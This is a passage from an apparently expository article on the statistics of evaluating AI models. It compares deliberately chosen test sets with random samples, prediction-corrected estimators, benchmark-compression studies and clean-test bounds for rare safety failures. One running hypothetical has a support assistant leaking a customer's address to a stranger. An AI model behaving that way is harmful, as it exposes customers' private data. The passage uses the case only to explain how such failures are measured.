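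Box and Draper mention unpublished work by C. L. Mallows that extends the theorem to regions where some inputs count more than others. For a support log, the test set should therefore have the same feature averages as the log. A random sample roughly achieves this for every feature, including those that nobody measured.

### Limiting the worst bias

The straight-line example assumes that the neglected part is a quadratic curve. Wiens (2025), in *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias*, assumes only a limit on its size. The true response is f(x)'θ + ψ(x), where θ holds the coefficients that fit best over the whole region and ψ is the misfit. For the worst possible ψ within the limit, the total squared error is proportional to

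(1 − ν) × variance + ν × worst squared bias

where ν, between 0 and 1, is the weight on bias. At ν = 0 the best design is the I-optimal one. At ν = 1 it is the uniform design, which gives every point in the region the same share of runs.

Wiens proves that, for a given cap on worst bias, some design that minimises this weighted sum of variance and worst bias has the lowest variance. If another design met the same cap with less variance, its weighted sum would be lower too, which is impossible. The same designs solve the reverse problem of minimising worst bias under a cap on variance.

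Wiens's example is a straight line over 40 equally spaced points. The scaled variance, summed over the points, is about 54 for the design with half its runs at each end and 80 for the uniform design. The worst squared bias is 20 for the end-point design and 1 for the uniform design, and that 1 comes entirely from the misfit itself. The bias reaches 20 when the misfit is concentrated at the two end points, where it distorts the whole fitted line. A support company could have a similar problem if its longest messages were all pasted email threads, which the assistant handles differently from everything else.

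With 200 tests and a noise standard deviation of 40 points, the uniform design has the smaller worst-case error once the typical misfit exceeds about half a percentage point. This very low threshold assumes the most damaging shape of misfit. Box and Draper thought that real functions are usually smoother than a worst-case analysis assumes. For the quadratic curve above, testing only at the ends multiplies the squared bias by 6, compared with 20 in Wiens's worst case.

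An experimenter can also choose a design in between. Wiens suggests looking at the square root of the worst squared bias divided by the variance. This ratio is about 0.61 for the ends-only design and 0.11 for the uniform one. In an illustration, Wiens aims for one third, which corresponds to ν = 0.28.

These results assume that the evaluator fits the predictor by least squares, that every point counts equally, and that errors are independent with equal variance. Pass-or-fail scores violate the equal-variance assumption. Wiens also lets the limit on the misfit shrink as 1/n, which keeps bias and variance comparable in large experiments. But a real predictor's misfit doesn't shrink when the company buys more tests, so the company should raise ν as its budget grows and move towards the uniform design. If each request in the log is one point, the uniform design weights every request equally,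 and a simple random sample approximates it.

### Predicting from nearby inputs

A less pessimistic approach is to assume that the misfit is similar at similar inputs. A Gaussian process does this by treating the response as a random function. Its kernel k(x, x′) is a formula for the covariance between the responses at two inputs, and it usually falls as they get further apart. If the evaluator knows the average response, the variance left at x after noisy tests at a set of inputs X is

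k(x, x) − k(x, X)[K + σ²I]⁻¹k(X, x)

where K holds the covariances among the tested inputs. Averaging this over the target distribution gives the integrated mean squared prediction error, the Gaussian-process version of the I-criterion. It resembles the formula that Smola used for benchmarks, except that the covariances come from distances between inputs instead of older scores. Like the ridge criterion, it includes the error from unknown departures, but only if the assumed kernel is right.

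Leatherman, Dean and Santner (2014), in *Designs for Computer Experiments that Minimize the Weighted Integrated Mean Square Prediction*, give each factor a number ρ, the correlation between the responses at two inputs that differ by half that factor's range. If the inputs differ by a fraction d of the range, the correlation is ρ raised to the power 4d². Suppose ρ is 0.25 and the engineer makes one noise-free run in the middle of the range. The remaining variance is about 10% of the original one tenth of the range away, 50% a quarter of the range away, and 94% at either end. A second run next to the first would mostly repeat it, so the criterion favours a run further away.

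The resulting designs spread their points out but don't place them at the edges of the region. In one 30-run, three-factor design by Leatherman and colleagues, every setting lies between 6% and 94% of its range. A run on the boundary would waste some of its information on inputs outside the region.

Space-filling designs also spread points out but don't require a kernel. Leatherman and colleagues compared two of them with eight designs that minimise the integrated error, using 280 artificial surfaces for each number of factors. The space-filling designs generally predicted worse. With 30 runs on surfaces where ρ was 0.75 for every factor, the upper-quartile squared error was 0.024 for the design that assumed this value and 0.054 for a space-filling design.

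A wrong assumption about ρ can reverse that advantage. One design was based on the assumption that one factor mattered little and the other two a lot. Its error was 0.41 on surfaces with that pattern, compared with 0.53 for the same space-filling design. But on one set of surfaces without that pattern, its error was 2.69, compared with 2.19 for the space-filling design. Leatherman and colleagues call this design risky unless the experimenter knows in advance which factors matter. All their surfaces came from Gaussian processes, so the study doesn't show what happens when distance is a poor guide to the response.

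### Can distance between prompts be trusted?

Distance between prompts usually means distance between their text embeddings. Suppose two refund requests differ only in whether the customer opened the package, and the kernel gives them a correlation of 0.99. After one noise-free test, the formula gives the other request a remaining variance of 2% of its original value, so the design will hardly ever select it. If the two results are unrelated, the expected squared error is 1.98 times the original variance, which is about 100 times the formula's value and twice the error of predicting the average.

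Embeddings appear to capture broad differences between prompts much better than fine ones. In *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) selected the largest set of prompts in which no two were closer than a chosen distance. They tested this method with 66 language models on four benchmarks. Nearby prompts tended to share a category and difficulty level, but the researchers concluded that they were not interchangeable.

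Their mildest settings removed 64% to 82% of the prompts, and the rank correlation with the full benchmark stayed at 0.97 to 0.98. However, random subsets of the same size came slightly closer to the full ranking on average. Spreading prompts out also changes the mix of topics, so a plain average over the selected prompts weights topics differently than the full benchmark does. In one selection from MMLU-Pro, mathematics fell from 12.5% of the prompts to 6.4%, while biology rose from 5.9% to 11.7%.

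*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Gaussian processes on prompts more directly. It chose the prompts that most reduced the variance of a language model's estimated mean failure rate, which is a c-optimal aim. It tried one kernel based on text embeddings and another based on how other language models' scores varied together.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a budget of 1% of each dataset, the version with unmodified embeddings had a larger error than random sampling on seven of nine datasets. In a setting that imitated a new benchmark, with a neutral starting guess of 50%, it had a smaller error on six of nine. The version with embeddings trained on earlier results beat random sampling on only four of the nine datasets in the main setting. The kernel based on scores had a smaller error than random sampling on all nine. These results cover only one language model, but they suggest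 that the covariance between prompts is useful when evaluators can measure it and unreliable when they infer it from text.

Yao and colleagues' embedding-based selection did beat random choice, but perhaps partly because their pool mixed 35 benchmarks.

The wording of a prompt can change the language model's answer, and Kjorvezir and colleagues cite earlier work documenting this sensitivity. Wording can also affect the embeddings, because some embedding systems take an instruction along with the text. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) argues that sensitivity to this instruction undermines comparisons between embedding systems. If the distances between embeddings change with the instruction, the selected test set will change too.

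The company can make its predictions more cautious by adding a separate variance for each request to the kernel, the term u from earlier. If u accounts for half of the variance, even nearly identical requests have a correlation of at most 0.5, and testing one leaves at least 75% of the other's variance. The company can use scores from an older assistant to estimate how large u should be. It would pair each request with its nearest neighbour and check whether their scores agree more often than those of random pairs on the same topic. If they don't, the kernel should use only the topic.

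### I-optimal designs with machine-learning predictors

An evaluator might choose items with a simple formula and then fit a random forest or a neural network to the results. Arboretti, Ceccato and colleagues (2022), in *Design choice and machine learning model performances*, simulated this for physical experiments. Their seven test functions, such as the motion of a piston and the flow of water through a borehole, had six factors each. For each function, they compared 12 designs with 52 runs, fitted seven kinds of predictor, and measured the errors on 1,000 separate points.

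The table gives the final ranks of five designs when the noise was the same everywhere. A rank of 1 is the best of 12, and ties are allowed. The noise is the standard deviation of the random error as a percentage of the response's standard deviation. A Latin hypercube spreads the runs over the full range of each factor. MaxPro is a space-filling design that keeps the runs well spread even if some factors turn out not to matter. This version uses only six levels per factor.

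| Design | No noise | 5% | 12.5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxPro, six levels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| I-optimal | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Random Latin hypercube | 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| D-optimal | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| I-optimal, 26 settings run twice | 11 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 4 |

I-optimal designs did well even with predictors they weren't made for. The six-level MaxPro design was the best overall because it also did very well when the noise varied with the response. Running half as many settings twice each usually made predictions worse. Gaussian processes predicted best when the noise was constant, ahead of quadratic regression, while deep neural networks did badly with so little data.

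These functions are much smoother than a language model's behaviour is likely to be, and the experimenter could set every factor. Pass-or-fail scores are also much noisier than the data in the table. If the features move the assistant's success rate by about 10 points and a single score has a standard deviation of 40 points, the noise is 400% on the table's scale. The last column is closest to this, and I-optimality tied for first there, but its noise is still far below 400%.

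### Checks before relying on the predictor

The most general check is to compare the model's predictions with actual scores on held-out prompts. The company draws these prompts at random from the target distribution and doesn't use them for selection or fitting. The sample has to be random because held-out items from an I-optimal set would measure only how well the predictor does on the kinds of inputs the design favours.

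Noise weakens this check. In the message-length example, the ends-only design has an average squared bias of 53 squared points, while a single score has a noise variance of 1,600. The company would need about 8,000 held-out requests to detect that bias at two standard errors from the average squared error alone. It needs far fewer requests if it fits a second, more flexible predictor and compares the two on the same held-out requests, because most of the noise cancels. About 500 would be enough if the second predictor were accurate. Comparing the average prediction with the average score in each topic can also show where the predictor is wrong.

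The company can use a lack-of-fit test to check its existing results for a particular kind of error. Box and Draper wanted designs that would reveal a wrong formula as well as limit its bias. In the straight-line example, the curve adds nb²(m₄ − c²) to the sum of squared residuals, where m₄ is the average of x⁴ over the tests. The last column of the table shows this signal.

| Tests placed at | Variance (÷ σ²/n) | Squared bias (÷ b²) | Signal (÷ nb²) |
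|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1, half each | 1.33 | 0.533 | 0 |
| −1, 0, 1 with shares 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1.67 | 0.117 | 0.250 |
| −1, 0, 1 with shares 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 2.00 | 0.089 | 0.222 |
| −0.577 and 0.577, half each | 2.00 | 0.089 | 0 |
| Evenly over the range | 2.00 | 0.089 | 0.089 |

The last three designs have the same variance and bias, but one of them cannot detect the curve. The second design, which is I-optimal for a quadratic, has low bias even when the evaluator fits only a straight line, and it gives the strongest signal in the table. So a company that suspects a curve can use the design for a quadratic and decide afterwards which formula to fit.

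For the test, the company compares the average score of ordinary messages with that of the very short and very long ones. With 200 tests in the second design and a curve of 10 points, the expected difference is about 1.8 standard errors. A test at the usual 5% level would detect the curve only about 42% of the time, so a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that the line is straight. The company should estimate noise from different requests with the same features, not from repeated runs of one prompt.

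Finally, the company can mix the two kinds of test set, choosing some requests for low variance and the rest to represent the traffic. The next table gives the typical error, in percentage points, when the company fits a straight line to 200 tests. In the mixed design, half the tests are at the ends and half are spread evenly.

| Curve b | Ends only | Mixed | Evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
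| 5 points | 4.9 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| 10 points | 8.0 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

The mixed design is never the worst of the three, and for a moderate curve it is the best. Wiens's intermediate designs are a similar compromise, but with optimised shares. If the company draws the representative half at random, it can first use that half as held-out data to test a predictor fitted to the other half, then fit the final predictor to all 200 requests. If the predictor does poorly, the company can still use the 100 random tests to estimate the overall success rate without a predictor or to correct the predictor's average.

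## Random sampling compared with deliberate selection

Survey statisticians have long used random samples to correct predictors. An I-optimal set predicts well only if the predictor has roughly the right form. With a random sample, the guarantee depends instead on the selection probabilities, which the company knows because it set them.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) argue for random sampling in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. They treat the scores of all items in the pool as fixed numbers, so the only randomness is in which items the evaluator draws. A valid 95% interval then contains the pool's true average score in about 95% of repeated draws, even if the language model behaves in ways no predictor captures. This mainly requires that every item have a known, nonzero chance of selection.

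### The sample mean

The simplest estimate is the average score of the drawn items. If the assistant passes a share p of the N requests in the pool and the company tests n of them, the standard error is about

√[(p(1 − p)/n) · (1 − n/N)]

For 200 requests from a pool of 10,000 and a pass rate of 90%, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points. Halving it takes about four times as many tests. The factor 1 − n/N hardly matters here, but it would cut the standard error by 29% if the company tested half the pool.

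Many evaluations of deployed systems don't use random samples. Human graders often see a conversation because a customer complained or a filter flagged it. If the assistant fails 10% of requests, and failed conversations are twice as likely as successful ones to reach a grader, the graders will see a failure rate of about 18%. Grading more conversations will make the company more confident in this estimate without correcting it. Kawano and colleagues simulated this with people's ratings of chatbot replies by sampling rejected replies at about twice the rate of others. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

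The plain average over an I-optimal set can be biased because the set contains too many unusual requests. The company would have to use the predictor to correct the bias.

### Correcting the mean with predictions

If source models have already answered every item, an evaluator can run a regression on a random sample in two ways. The first treats each source model as a data point and estimates how a model's scores on the sampled items relate to its score on the whole benchmark. The evaluator then applies that relationship to the new language model. The second treats each sampled item as a data point and estimates how the new model's result on an item relates to the source models' results on it. The regression then predicts the new model's result on every untested item.

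Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) uses the second kind of regression. The propensity is an item's probability of selection, and the predictions are the augmentation. When every item has the same probability, the estimate is

tested average + (1 − n/N) · (average prediction for untested items − average prediction for tested items)

Suppose the company tests 100 of 1,000 requests and the assistant passes 70%. The predictor's average is 74% for the tested requests and 80% for the other 900, so the tested requests seem to be 6 points harder than the rest. The estimated pass rate for all 1,000 is 70 + 0.9 × 6 = 75.4%.

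We can also get 75.4% by starting with the average prediction over all 1,000 requests, which is 79.4%. Predictions on the tested requests were 4 points too high on average, so we subtract 4 points. If every prediction were another 20 points higher, the average prediction and the correction would both rise by 20 points, and the estimate would stay the same. Kawano and colleagues note that this correction, which AI researchers call prediction-powered inference, is the same as the difference estimator in survey sampling.

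The benefit depends on the correlation ρ between predictions and scores. With well-scaled predictions and a large pool, the estimate's variance is about 1 − ρ² times that of the sample mean. A correlation of 0.5 lowers the standard error by 13%, and 0.7 lowers it by 29%.

Poor predictions can make the estimate worse than the sample mean. In a deforestation example in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), a weak predictor raised the number of labels needed to reach a conclusion from 35 to 40. Evaluators commonly address this by regressing the scores on the predictions and multiplying the correction by the estimated slope. If the predictions are useless, the slope is close to zero, so the estimate stays close to the sample mean.

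### Sampling with unequal probabilities

The company can test some requests more often than others and still get an unbiased estimate, as long as it knows each request's probability of selection. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides each tested request's score by that probability, adds up the results and divides by the pool size, N. Suppose a pool has 9,000 order requests and 1,000 account-security requests, and the company tests 100 of each. Each tested order request then represents 90 requests, and each tested security request represents 10. If 95 order requests and 70 security requests pass, the estimate is (95 × 90 + 70 × 10)/10,000 = 92.5%, whereas the unweighted average is 82.5%.

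With a prediction correction, the best sampling probabilities are proportional to the expected size of the predictor's error. For pass-or-fail scores with a predicted success rate p, they are proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is Neyman allocation applied to single items. A request with a 99% predicted chance of success is a fifth as likely to be selected as one with a 50% chance.

The predictor's estimate of its own uncertainty can be wrong, though. Suppose the company makes 100 draws from 1,000 requests, and one request with a 99% predicted chance of success fails. This failure would lower the estimated success rate by about one percentage point if all requests were equally likely to be drawn, but by almost ten if that request were only a tenth as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports a case in which extreme probabilities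 made uncertainty-based sampling less precise than uniform sampling. It proposes estimating how good the uncertainty scores are and choosing sampling probabilities between the uniform and uncertainty-based ones.

The evaluator can also update the predictor and the probabilities after every answer. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, make one estimate per round and average them:

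(sum of known scores + sum of predictions for the other items)/N + (y − f)/(Nq)

In this formula, y is the score of the newly drawn item, f is its predicted score, and q is the probability with which the evaluator drew it from the remaining items. The last term, averaged over the possible draws, cancels the predictor's total error on the remaining items, so the estimate is unbiased for any predictor that uses only earlier answers. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) uses the same idea with a predictor that learns from other language models' results. Huang and colleagues tested a scheme that gives the rounds unequal weights.

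On eight datasets, Wu and colleagues' method was usually more efficient than an earlier method that goes through items in a fixed order and decides whether to label each. The extra adaptivity sometimes helped and sometimes hurt compared with simpler baselines such as uniform sampling.

### Eleven methods on 19 benchmarks

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports the broadest comparison of random and selected items. The researchers tested 11 methods, five already in use for this purpose and six that they added, including AIPW. They used 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. Most of the benchmarks test language models, but the set also includes ImageNet, a test for image classifiers.

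The first experiment used a randomly chosen three-quarters of the models as source models. For each remaining model, each method could use 50 items to estimate the model's average score on the full benchmark. This procedure was repeated 100 times per benchmark.

Regression on a random sample, with each source model as a data point, cut the average error by 37% compared with the sample mean. Trying 10,000 random subsets and keeping the one that did best in cross-validation cut the error by 42%. The earlier leading method, GP-IRT, which clusters items by their IRT parameters, cut it by 30%, as did AIPW. The simple regression therefore beat methods that select items deliberately, and searching for a better subset cut the error by only five more percentage points.

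The second experiment was closer to testing a new flagship language model, because the source models were the worst-scoring half on each benchmark and the test models were the top 30%. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Similar models, 200 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
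|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of random items | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on random items | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, regression | 2.7 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| GP-IRT | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

For stronger models, regression on a random sample had almost three times the error of the sample mean, and using four times as many items barely reduced that error. Most of it was bias, because the regression was fitted only to weak models and predicted strong ones poorly however many items they answered. None of the earlier methods consistently beat the sample mean for these stronger models.

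AIPW improved on random sampling on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, because it uses the random sample to correct its predictions. But its average improvement was only 12.6% with 50 items and 2.3% with 200. Zhang and colleagues point out that AIPW can reduce variance less when the sample makes up more of the benchmark. The predictions may also be worse for stronger models. In a large pool, a 30% cut in error corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7 between predictions and scores, and a 13% cut to about 0.5.

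They also measured how often a new model and the source models passed and failed the same items, beyond the agreement expected from their overall scores. Almost every method, including AIPW, had larger errors for models that were less similar to the source models. The sample mean did not show this pattern.

In Zhang and colleagues' results, random sampling with twice as many items beats every method for stronger models. The mean of 100 random items had an average error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for AIPW with 50. They say this also holds for similar models, but there the average error was 3.3 points with 100 random items and 2.7 for the best method with 50.

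### What the variance bound explains

These results fit the earlier finding that no choice of n tests can bring the variance of a predicted mean below σ²/n, and that a random sample with regression already comes close to that limit. Once the regression has used the information from the source models, selection can remove only the small remaining excess over σ²/n. For similar models, regression lowered the error from 4.8 to 2.9 points, and searching for a better subset lowered it only to 2.7.

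The bound is only a partial explanation, because it assumes an unbiased fit, equal noise and unrelated errors. A regression across source models is biased because it pulls predictions towards the source models' average. When the new model resembles them, this can reduce variance more than it increases squared bias. Noise also differs between items, and two items can share a difficulty that the predictor misses, so testing one partly replaces testing the other. A selection method can exploit these patterns if they also hold for the new model.

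The bound also applies only to an average. Zhang and colleagues did not test predictions for single items or for many separate tasks, where I-optimality is more useful. This may be why selection helped more in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, which used V-optimal selection to predict scores on 112 tasks.

### Studies where selection helped

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found a larger benefit from selection when estimating the same kind of average. Their method, minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), starts with the item whose results have the highest mutual information with the source models' full scores. At each later step, it adds the item with the highest ratio of mutual information with the full score to average mutual information with the items already chosen. This favours informative items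 that don't repeat one another.

They then predict the full score by kernel ridge regression with a quadratic kernel. This is ridge regression on the scores of single items and the products of pairs, so passing two particular items can change the predicted score by more or less than the sum of their separate effects.

The table gives the root mean squared error in percentage points on benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 30 source models and 10% of the items. For the new-family column, the researchers excluded all relatives of the tested models from the source models and left out one of the seven benchmarks. The stronger models are again the top 30%, predicted from the bottom half.

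| Method | Similar models | New model family | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR, quadratic regression | 1.93 | 1.92 | 11.36 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, quadratic regression | 2.31 | 2.28 | 11.18 |
| AIPW | 3.02 | 3.06 | 3.57 |
| Mean of random items | 3.54 | 3.34 | 3.82 |

For similar models, mRMR had 16% less error than the search with the same regression. For stronger models, its error was about three times that of the plain mean, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues. Bowyer and colleagues warn against using their item sets for language models much better or worse than the source models, because such models might pass or fail every item. A new model family caused no such problem, which suggests that a gap in ability does more harm than an unfamiliar developer.

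The two studies also differ in their budgets and source models. One budget was ten percent of MMLU-Pro, or about 1,200 questions, and the other was 50 questions. Bowyer and colleagues had only 30 source models, which they chose to cover the whole range of scores, while Zhang and colleagues had at least 63. With 30, the search could compare its 10,000 subsets on only seven or eight held-out models, so it may often have picked a subset that did well by chance. This would make mRMR look better by comparison. But mRMR also did poorly with very few source models, and it had no consistent advantage over the search on summarisation tasks with continuous scores.

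*BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) reports that selection can help even when the new models are stronger than the source models. Its predictor groups items with identical results from all the source models, and assumes that a new model will do similarly well on groups with similar results. The method then chooses the item that most reduces uncertainty about the overall score. The researchers tested it on the ten best models for each of seven benchmarks, discarded the next 20% to create a gap in ability, and drew the source models from the rest. The method had the lowest error in nearly all cases.

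The difference may arise partly because BayesAME keeps updating its predictions for untested items as the new model answers. It also uses the actual scores of the tested items, so its error falls to zero once it has run the whole benchmark. The researchers measured errors at every test size up to the full benchmark and gave more weight to those at larger sizes, which favors a method whose error falls to zero. A company that can run only 50 tests would care more about errors at small test sizes.

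BayesAME draws items at random when many of them share the same results, because the groups are too coarse to show which items are informative. This happened on three of the benchmarks with pass-or-fail scores, for both similar and stronger models. The support company would have the same problem if it had pass-or-fail results from only 12 earlier versions of its assistant. Continuous scores, such as the probability a language model gives to the correct answer, make more items distinguishable, and using them improved the estimates considerably.

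### Deciding whether an update is better

A developer who changes a language model often needs to decide whether to adopt the new version more than they need a score for it. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, studied how to make that decision with as few human labels as possible. In their setting, the old and new versions have already answered every prompt, and another language model, the judge, has estimated which answers are correct. Their approach therefore reduces the number of answers people grade, but not the number of prompts the models run.

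A prompt's outcome is 1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The update is an improvement if the average outcome exceeds a tolerance δ, a deterioration if it is below −δ, and negligible in between. Labelling can stop as soon as the evidence is conclusive, and the chance of a wrong decision stays below a level α that the developer sets.

Each label gives an estimate of the average outcome:

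Z = average judge prediction + (outcome − judge prediction)/r

Here r is the prompt's probability of selection relative to uniform sampling. To test for improvement, the procedure starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λ(Z − δ) after each draw, where λ is the bet size. If the update is not an improvement, the wealth does not grow on average, so it rarely gets large. The procedure declares an improvement when the wealth reaches 2/α, or 40 for a 5% error level.

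The wealth must never become negative, so the worst possible label limits the bet, which can make Neyman allocation work badly here. Suppose there are two prompts. For the first, the judge gives a 99% chance that only the new version is correct and splits the rest equally between the other two outcomes. For the second, it gives a 40% chance that only the new version is correct and a 40% chance that only the old one is. Neyman allocation selects the first prompt about a sixth as often as the second, because the judge's prediction for it is nearly certain. But if the first prompt's outcome were −1, dividing by the small r would make Z about −6.1. With a tolerance of 0.05, the largest safe bet is then 0.16, compared with 0.65 under uniform sampling. The smaller bet slows the growth of the wealth even if the judge is right every time.

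Zhou and colleagues derive the design under which the wealth grows fastest. Each prompt's probability of being sampled has a minimum proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the judge's prediction. Above that minimum, the design sets the probabilities so that a small increase would bring the same benefit for any prompt. When the best bets are small, the minimum has little effect and the design approaches Neyman allocation.

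They compared this design, called SOLD, with other designs in simulations and on four real updates evaluated on MMLU-Pro, where Claude Opus 5.5 was the judge. The table gives the average number of labels relative to SOLD.

| Design | Simulations | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SOLD | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Uniform sampling, corrected by the judge | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Half Neyman, half uniform, corrected by the judge | 1.64 | 1.82 |
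| Uniform sampling without the judge | 2.45 | 5.41 |
| Neyman allocation, corrected by the judge | 6.49 | 9.47 |

Most of the reduction in labels comes from the judge's correction, which uniform sampling can also use. The better design reduces the labels needed by another 14% in the simulations and 26% on MMLU-Pro. A more accurate judge makes Neyman allocation worse. In one difficult simulated case, Neyman allocation needed 1,426 labels when the judge was 93.3% accurate and 2,743 when it was 99.9% accurate.

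The results also depend on whether the judge's stated probabilities are accurate. In simulations where the judge was severely overconfident, SOLD needed almost twice as many labels unless it re-estimated the judge's probabilities as labels arrived. Neyman allocation was designed for estimating an average with a fixed number of tests, and it remains a sensible choice for that problem.

### Combining selection with random sampling

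The simplest way to combine the two methods is to set the number of tests per topic deliberately, for example by the square-root rule, and draw the requests within each topic at random. The overall estimate is then unbiased if the company weights each topic by its share of requests.

The success rate of a topic with few tests is uncertain, so Kawano and colleagues combine each topic's estimate with a prediction from a regression across topics. The weight on the topic's own estimate is v/(v + d), where d is that estimate's variance and v is the variance of the true rates around the regression. For example, if true rates typically differ from the regression by 5 points and the topic's own estimate has a standard error of 7 points, that estimate gets about a third of the weight. Combining the two improved accuracy on a benchmark and on graded conversations with deployed agents.

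An evaluator can also use an I-optimal design to set sampling probabilities. The relaxation method described earlier gives each request a fractional weight, and the company can draw each request with a probability halfway between its weight and the uniform probability. Every request then has at least half its uniform probability, so no result counts more than twice as much as it would under uniform sampling. With a prediction correction whose errors average zero, the variance of the overall estimate is at most about twice that of uniform sampling, even if the design is useless.

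Random sampling can also precede deliberate selection. When Cordero Encinar and colleagues evaluate several language models together, they first run all of them on a random 10% of the items, because early estimates of how the models' results are related could otherwise bias the selection.

Finally, the company could use the mix from the previous section, with 100 requests chosen by design and 100 drawn at random from the remaining 9,900. It fits the predictor only to the 100 requests chosen by design. To get an unbiased estimate of the success rate on the other 9,900, it takes the average prediction for them and adds the average error (actual score minus prediction) on the random 100. It then combines this estimate with the known scores of the 100 requests chosen by design to get the overall success rate.

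Splitting the tests this way makes the overall estimate less precise, because only the random half is used to correct the average. If single scores have a standard deviation of 40 points and the predictions correlate at 0.3 with them, the standard error with 100 random tests is about 3.8 points. With 200 random tests, it would be 2.8 points for the sample mean and about 2.7 with a prediction correction. A company that only wants the overall success rate should therefore make all its tests random. The designed half is worthwhile only if it improves predictions for individual requests.

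## Safety evaluations, rare failures and changing inputs

Neither half of such a mixed test set would reliably catch the rare disaster from the introduction, in which the assistant gives a customer's address to a stranger on one request in 10,000. If a leak scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a predictor that always predicts "no leak" is wrong by 1 on one request in 10,000 and exactly right on the others, so its mean squared error is only 0.0001. Despite this low error, the predictor can't help prevent any leaks.

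A company that minimises average error gains almost nothing by predicting leaks more accurately. If the assistant also mishandles 10% of requests in ordinary ways, always predicting that it won't gives a mean squared error of 0.1. Cutting that error by a thousandth lowers the total error as much as predicting every leak perfectly.

### What a clean test proves

At a rate of one leak per 10,000 requests, about 100 leaks are expected among the year's million requests. A random sample of 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of containing no leaks.

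After a clean test, the company can put an upper limit on the leak rate. The limit is the rate p at which n results would all be clean 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n, this gives a limit of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 clean results the limit is 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 leaks a year.

Stronger claims need many more tests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how many clean results would count as evidence that a failure rate is only half of some feared rate. The table gives the number of independent tests needed for three feared rates.

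| What the clean result should achieve | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a 5% chance of a clean result at the feared rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds of the feared rate fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds of the feared rate fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The last row applies to a company that initially considers the two rates equally likely and thinks releasing the worse assistant would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. At the $1.84 a run mentioned earlier, 92,097 tests would cost about $170,000. Ordinary benchmarks are good enough for common failures. The safety benchmark AdvBench has 520 prompts, and Kaur's figures imply that seeing no failures on that many prompts lowers the odds of a 1-in-100 failure rate about 14-fold.

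These numbers assume independent tests. Suppose the company writes 100 scenarios and makes ten variants of each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1. Kaur's correction then divides the 1,000 tests by 1.9, so they count as about 526 independent tests.

Grading errors also matter more when failures are rare. In 10,000 random tests, the company expects one real leak. A grader that wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000 would add ten false alarms, so someone has to check every flagged reply by hand. Leaks that the grader misses are harder to find, because they are among thousands of replies marked as safe.

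### Weighting by harm

The company can give leaks more weight in the design. Suppose 10% of requests concern account security, and all the leaks happen there, at a rate of 1 per 1,000 account-security requests. The other 90% of requests fail in ordinary ways 10% of the time. The table shows how different criteria would divide 1,000 tests if the company knew these rates.

| Criterion | Security tests | Chance of seeing a leak |
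|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the traffic | 100 | 10% |
| I-optimal, errors in probability | 34 | 3% |
| I-optimal, squared errors on security count 1,000 times | 526 | 41% |
| Smallest maximum variance, errors in probability | 11 | 1% |
| Smallest maximum variance, errors in log odds | 989 | 63% |

Plain I-optimality gives the dangerous topic only a third of the tests that random sampling would. Scores that are almost always "safe" have very little variance, so the formula treats the topic as needing few tests. G-optimality, which minimises the largest prediction variance, gives the topic even fewer tests on the probability scale but more on the log-odds scale. A company that switches to a worst-case criterion therefore still has to choose the scale carefully.

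Harm weights help, but even if all 1,000 tests concerned security, the company would have a 37% chance of seeing no leak. It gains more by finding out where leaks are likely. If they happen only when someone asks about another person's account, and such requests are 1% of the traffic, the leak rate among them is 1 in 100. Then 300 tests of such requests have a 95% chance of finding at least one leak.

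If a pilot found no leaks, the estimated variance would be zero, as in the earlier pilot of refund requests, and the weights would have no effect. After 100 security tests without a leak, the company should assume the highest plausible leak rate, about 3% by the rule of three, instead of zero. The company also can't give weight to a kind of harm that nobody has thought of.

### Searching for failures

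Companies therefore also search for failures directly. In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system misbehave and use each result to decide what to try next. One reproduced leak proves that the assistant can leak addresses, even if it passed a thousand other tests.

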